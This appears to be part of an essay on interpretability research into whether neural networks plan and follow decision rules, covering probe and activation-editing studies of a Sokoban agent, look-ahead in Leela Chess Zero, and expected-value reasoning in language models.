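The strongest evidence that a network's choice can depend on an internal model of the future comes from games. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned to play by trial and error, with no built-in model of the game. They trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together these readings formed connected routes, which became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

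The researchers then tested the routes on levels with both a short and a long solution. The agent normally took the short route. They used the probes' directions to mark squares along that route as "never" and to mark the start of the long route. Across the agent's three layers, 90% to 99% of these edits made it walk the long route and solve the level, and 56% to 81% of similar edits made it push a box along the long route. Edits in random directions succeeded 4% to 34% of the time.

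These edits steered the agent rather than swapping activations between runs, but each was predicted to produce a whole sequence of moves, which is less likely to happen by accident than a single changed answer. They show that the agent acts on its represented plan, but not how it chooses between plans, because writing "never" onto a route removes an option without changing its value. Bush and colleagues' evidence that the agent evaluates plans consists mainly of examples in which it drops a bad route for a better one. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) objects that most of the simple levels in that work do not require long-term planning, and tests its own probes on levels that a greedy player cannot solve.

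Similar evidence comes from a chess network that was not built for research. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the part of the engine Leela Chess Zero that picks a move in a single pass, without outside search. They chose puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not, and patched the network's state at one square at a time with its value from a slightly altered board. Patching the square where the player's next move would land, after the opponent's reply, lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take its probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most important unrelated square lowered them by only 0.55. A probe also identified that later move correctly 92% of the time.

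*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extended this to the seventh move, counting both players' moves, and found signs that Leela considers several lines of play. The effects varied greatly between types of puzzle. These patches damage information about a future move to measure what is lost. A full test of the look-ahead algorithm would replace one planned continuation with another and predict which first move Leela should then prefer.

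Both networks represent their own future acts, and the policy-evidential rule needs a variable that does this. But nothing is hidden in Sokoban or chess, so there is nothing for a planned move to be evidence about.

#### When the network finds the answer and plays something else

A later study of Leela, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), found that look-ahead can work without determining the move. The researchers converted the state after each layer into the move that Leela would make if the later layers contributed nothing. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. The usual signs of look-ahead were present in these puzzles too. Most of the correct moves were part of a sacrifice, and Leela usually replaced them with quieter moves. When the researchers steered the network away from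 its bias toward safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

Leela also has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning from a given position. In 97.0% of the failed puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move Leela chose. This shows that one output of a network can give accurate values while another selects an option those values rank lower. It doesn't mean that Leela compared the two ratings when selecting its move, because obtaining them requires running the network again on each new position.

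A preference of this kind could make an experimenter misidentify a decision rule. Suppose a network follows the conditional rule but has a fixed preference for taking two boxes, worth 1 unit. With q = 0.9, it takes one box only when 0.8M exceeds 2, so its choice flips at M = 2.5. A network that has no such preference but averages the conditional and interventional rules has a D of 0.4 and also flips at M = 2.5. The two networks flip at the same M for every q, so changing q does not distinguish them, but changing the amount in the small box does. If that box holds 3 units, the first network flips when 0.8M exceeds 4, at M = 5, and the second when 0.4M exceeds 3, at M = 7.5.

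### Whether credence, utility and comparison are separate variables

The comparison has the best support of the variables that a decision rule needs. Alpaca's checks on the two bounds could be swapped between inputs, and an algorithm with these checks matched the network better than rival algorithms that give the same answers. The result also held when the wording changed. The evidence on credences is mixed. Okcu and colleagues could read some facts about the agent's situation from its activations but had little success changing its moves by editing those activations, and the help-seeking models responded much more to their own confidence than to a stated probability. Utilities have the least support. None of these experiments changed how much a network valued an outcome while holding the outcome's probability fixed, then checked whether the effect on the choice was larger at higher probabilities.

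The studies conflict on whether language models calculate expected values without written reasoning. Nearly all the models in the St. Petersburg study bid exactly $21, while the models in the help-seeking study often failed at a calculation that took little more than subtraction. The St. Petersburg group included much more capable models, but Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B were in both studies, so capability probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Familiarity may also matter, because the St. Petersburg game is centuries old and appears in many textbooks, whereas the scoring rules for consulting an expert were new. If familiarity explains the difference, a search for M × D could succeed on textbook gambles but fail on a newly written story.

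Editing activations also redirected choices much more easily in the Sokoban agent than in gpt-oss-20b, where it worked poorly. The Sokoban agent stores its plan square by square, so the researchers knew where to intervene, and they repeated the edits as the agent moved. A language model that reasons in writing may spread the same information over hundreds of tokens. Testing for a decision rule will probably be easier in small agents or in models that answer without reasoning first, although the models people most want to understand usually do reason first.

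No act in these tasks is evidence about anything it does not cause. Consulting the expert doesn't reveal how accurate the expert is, and a bid gives no information about how the coin will land. So even a perfect match with expected utility would have been consistent with all three rules, as it is with ordinary gambles.
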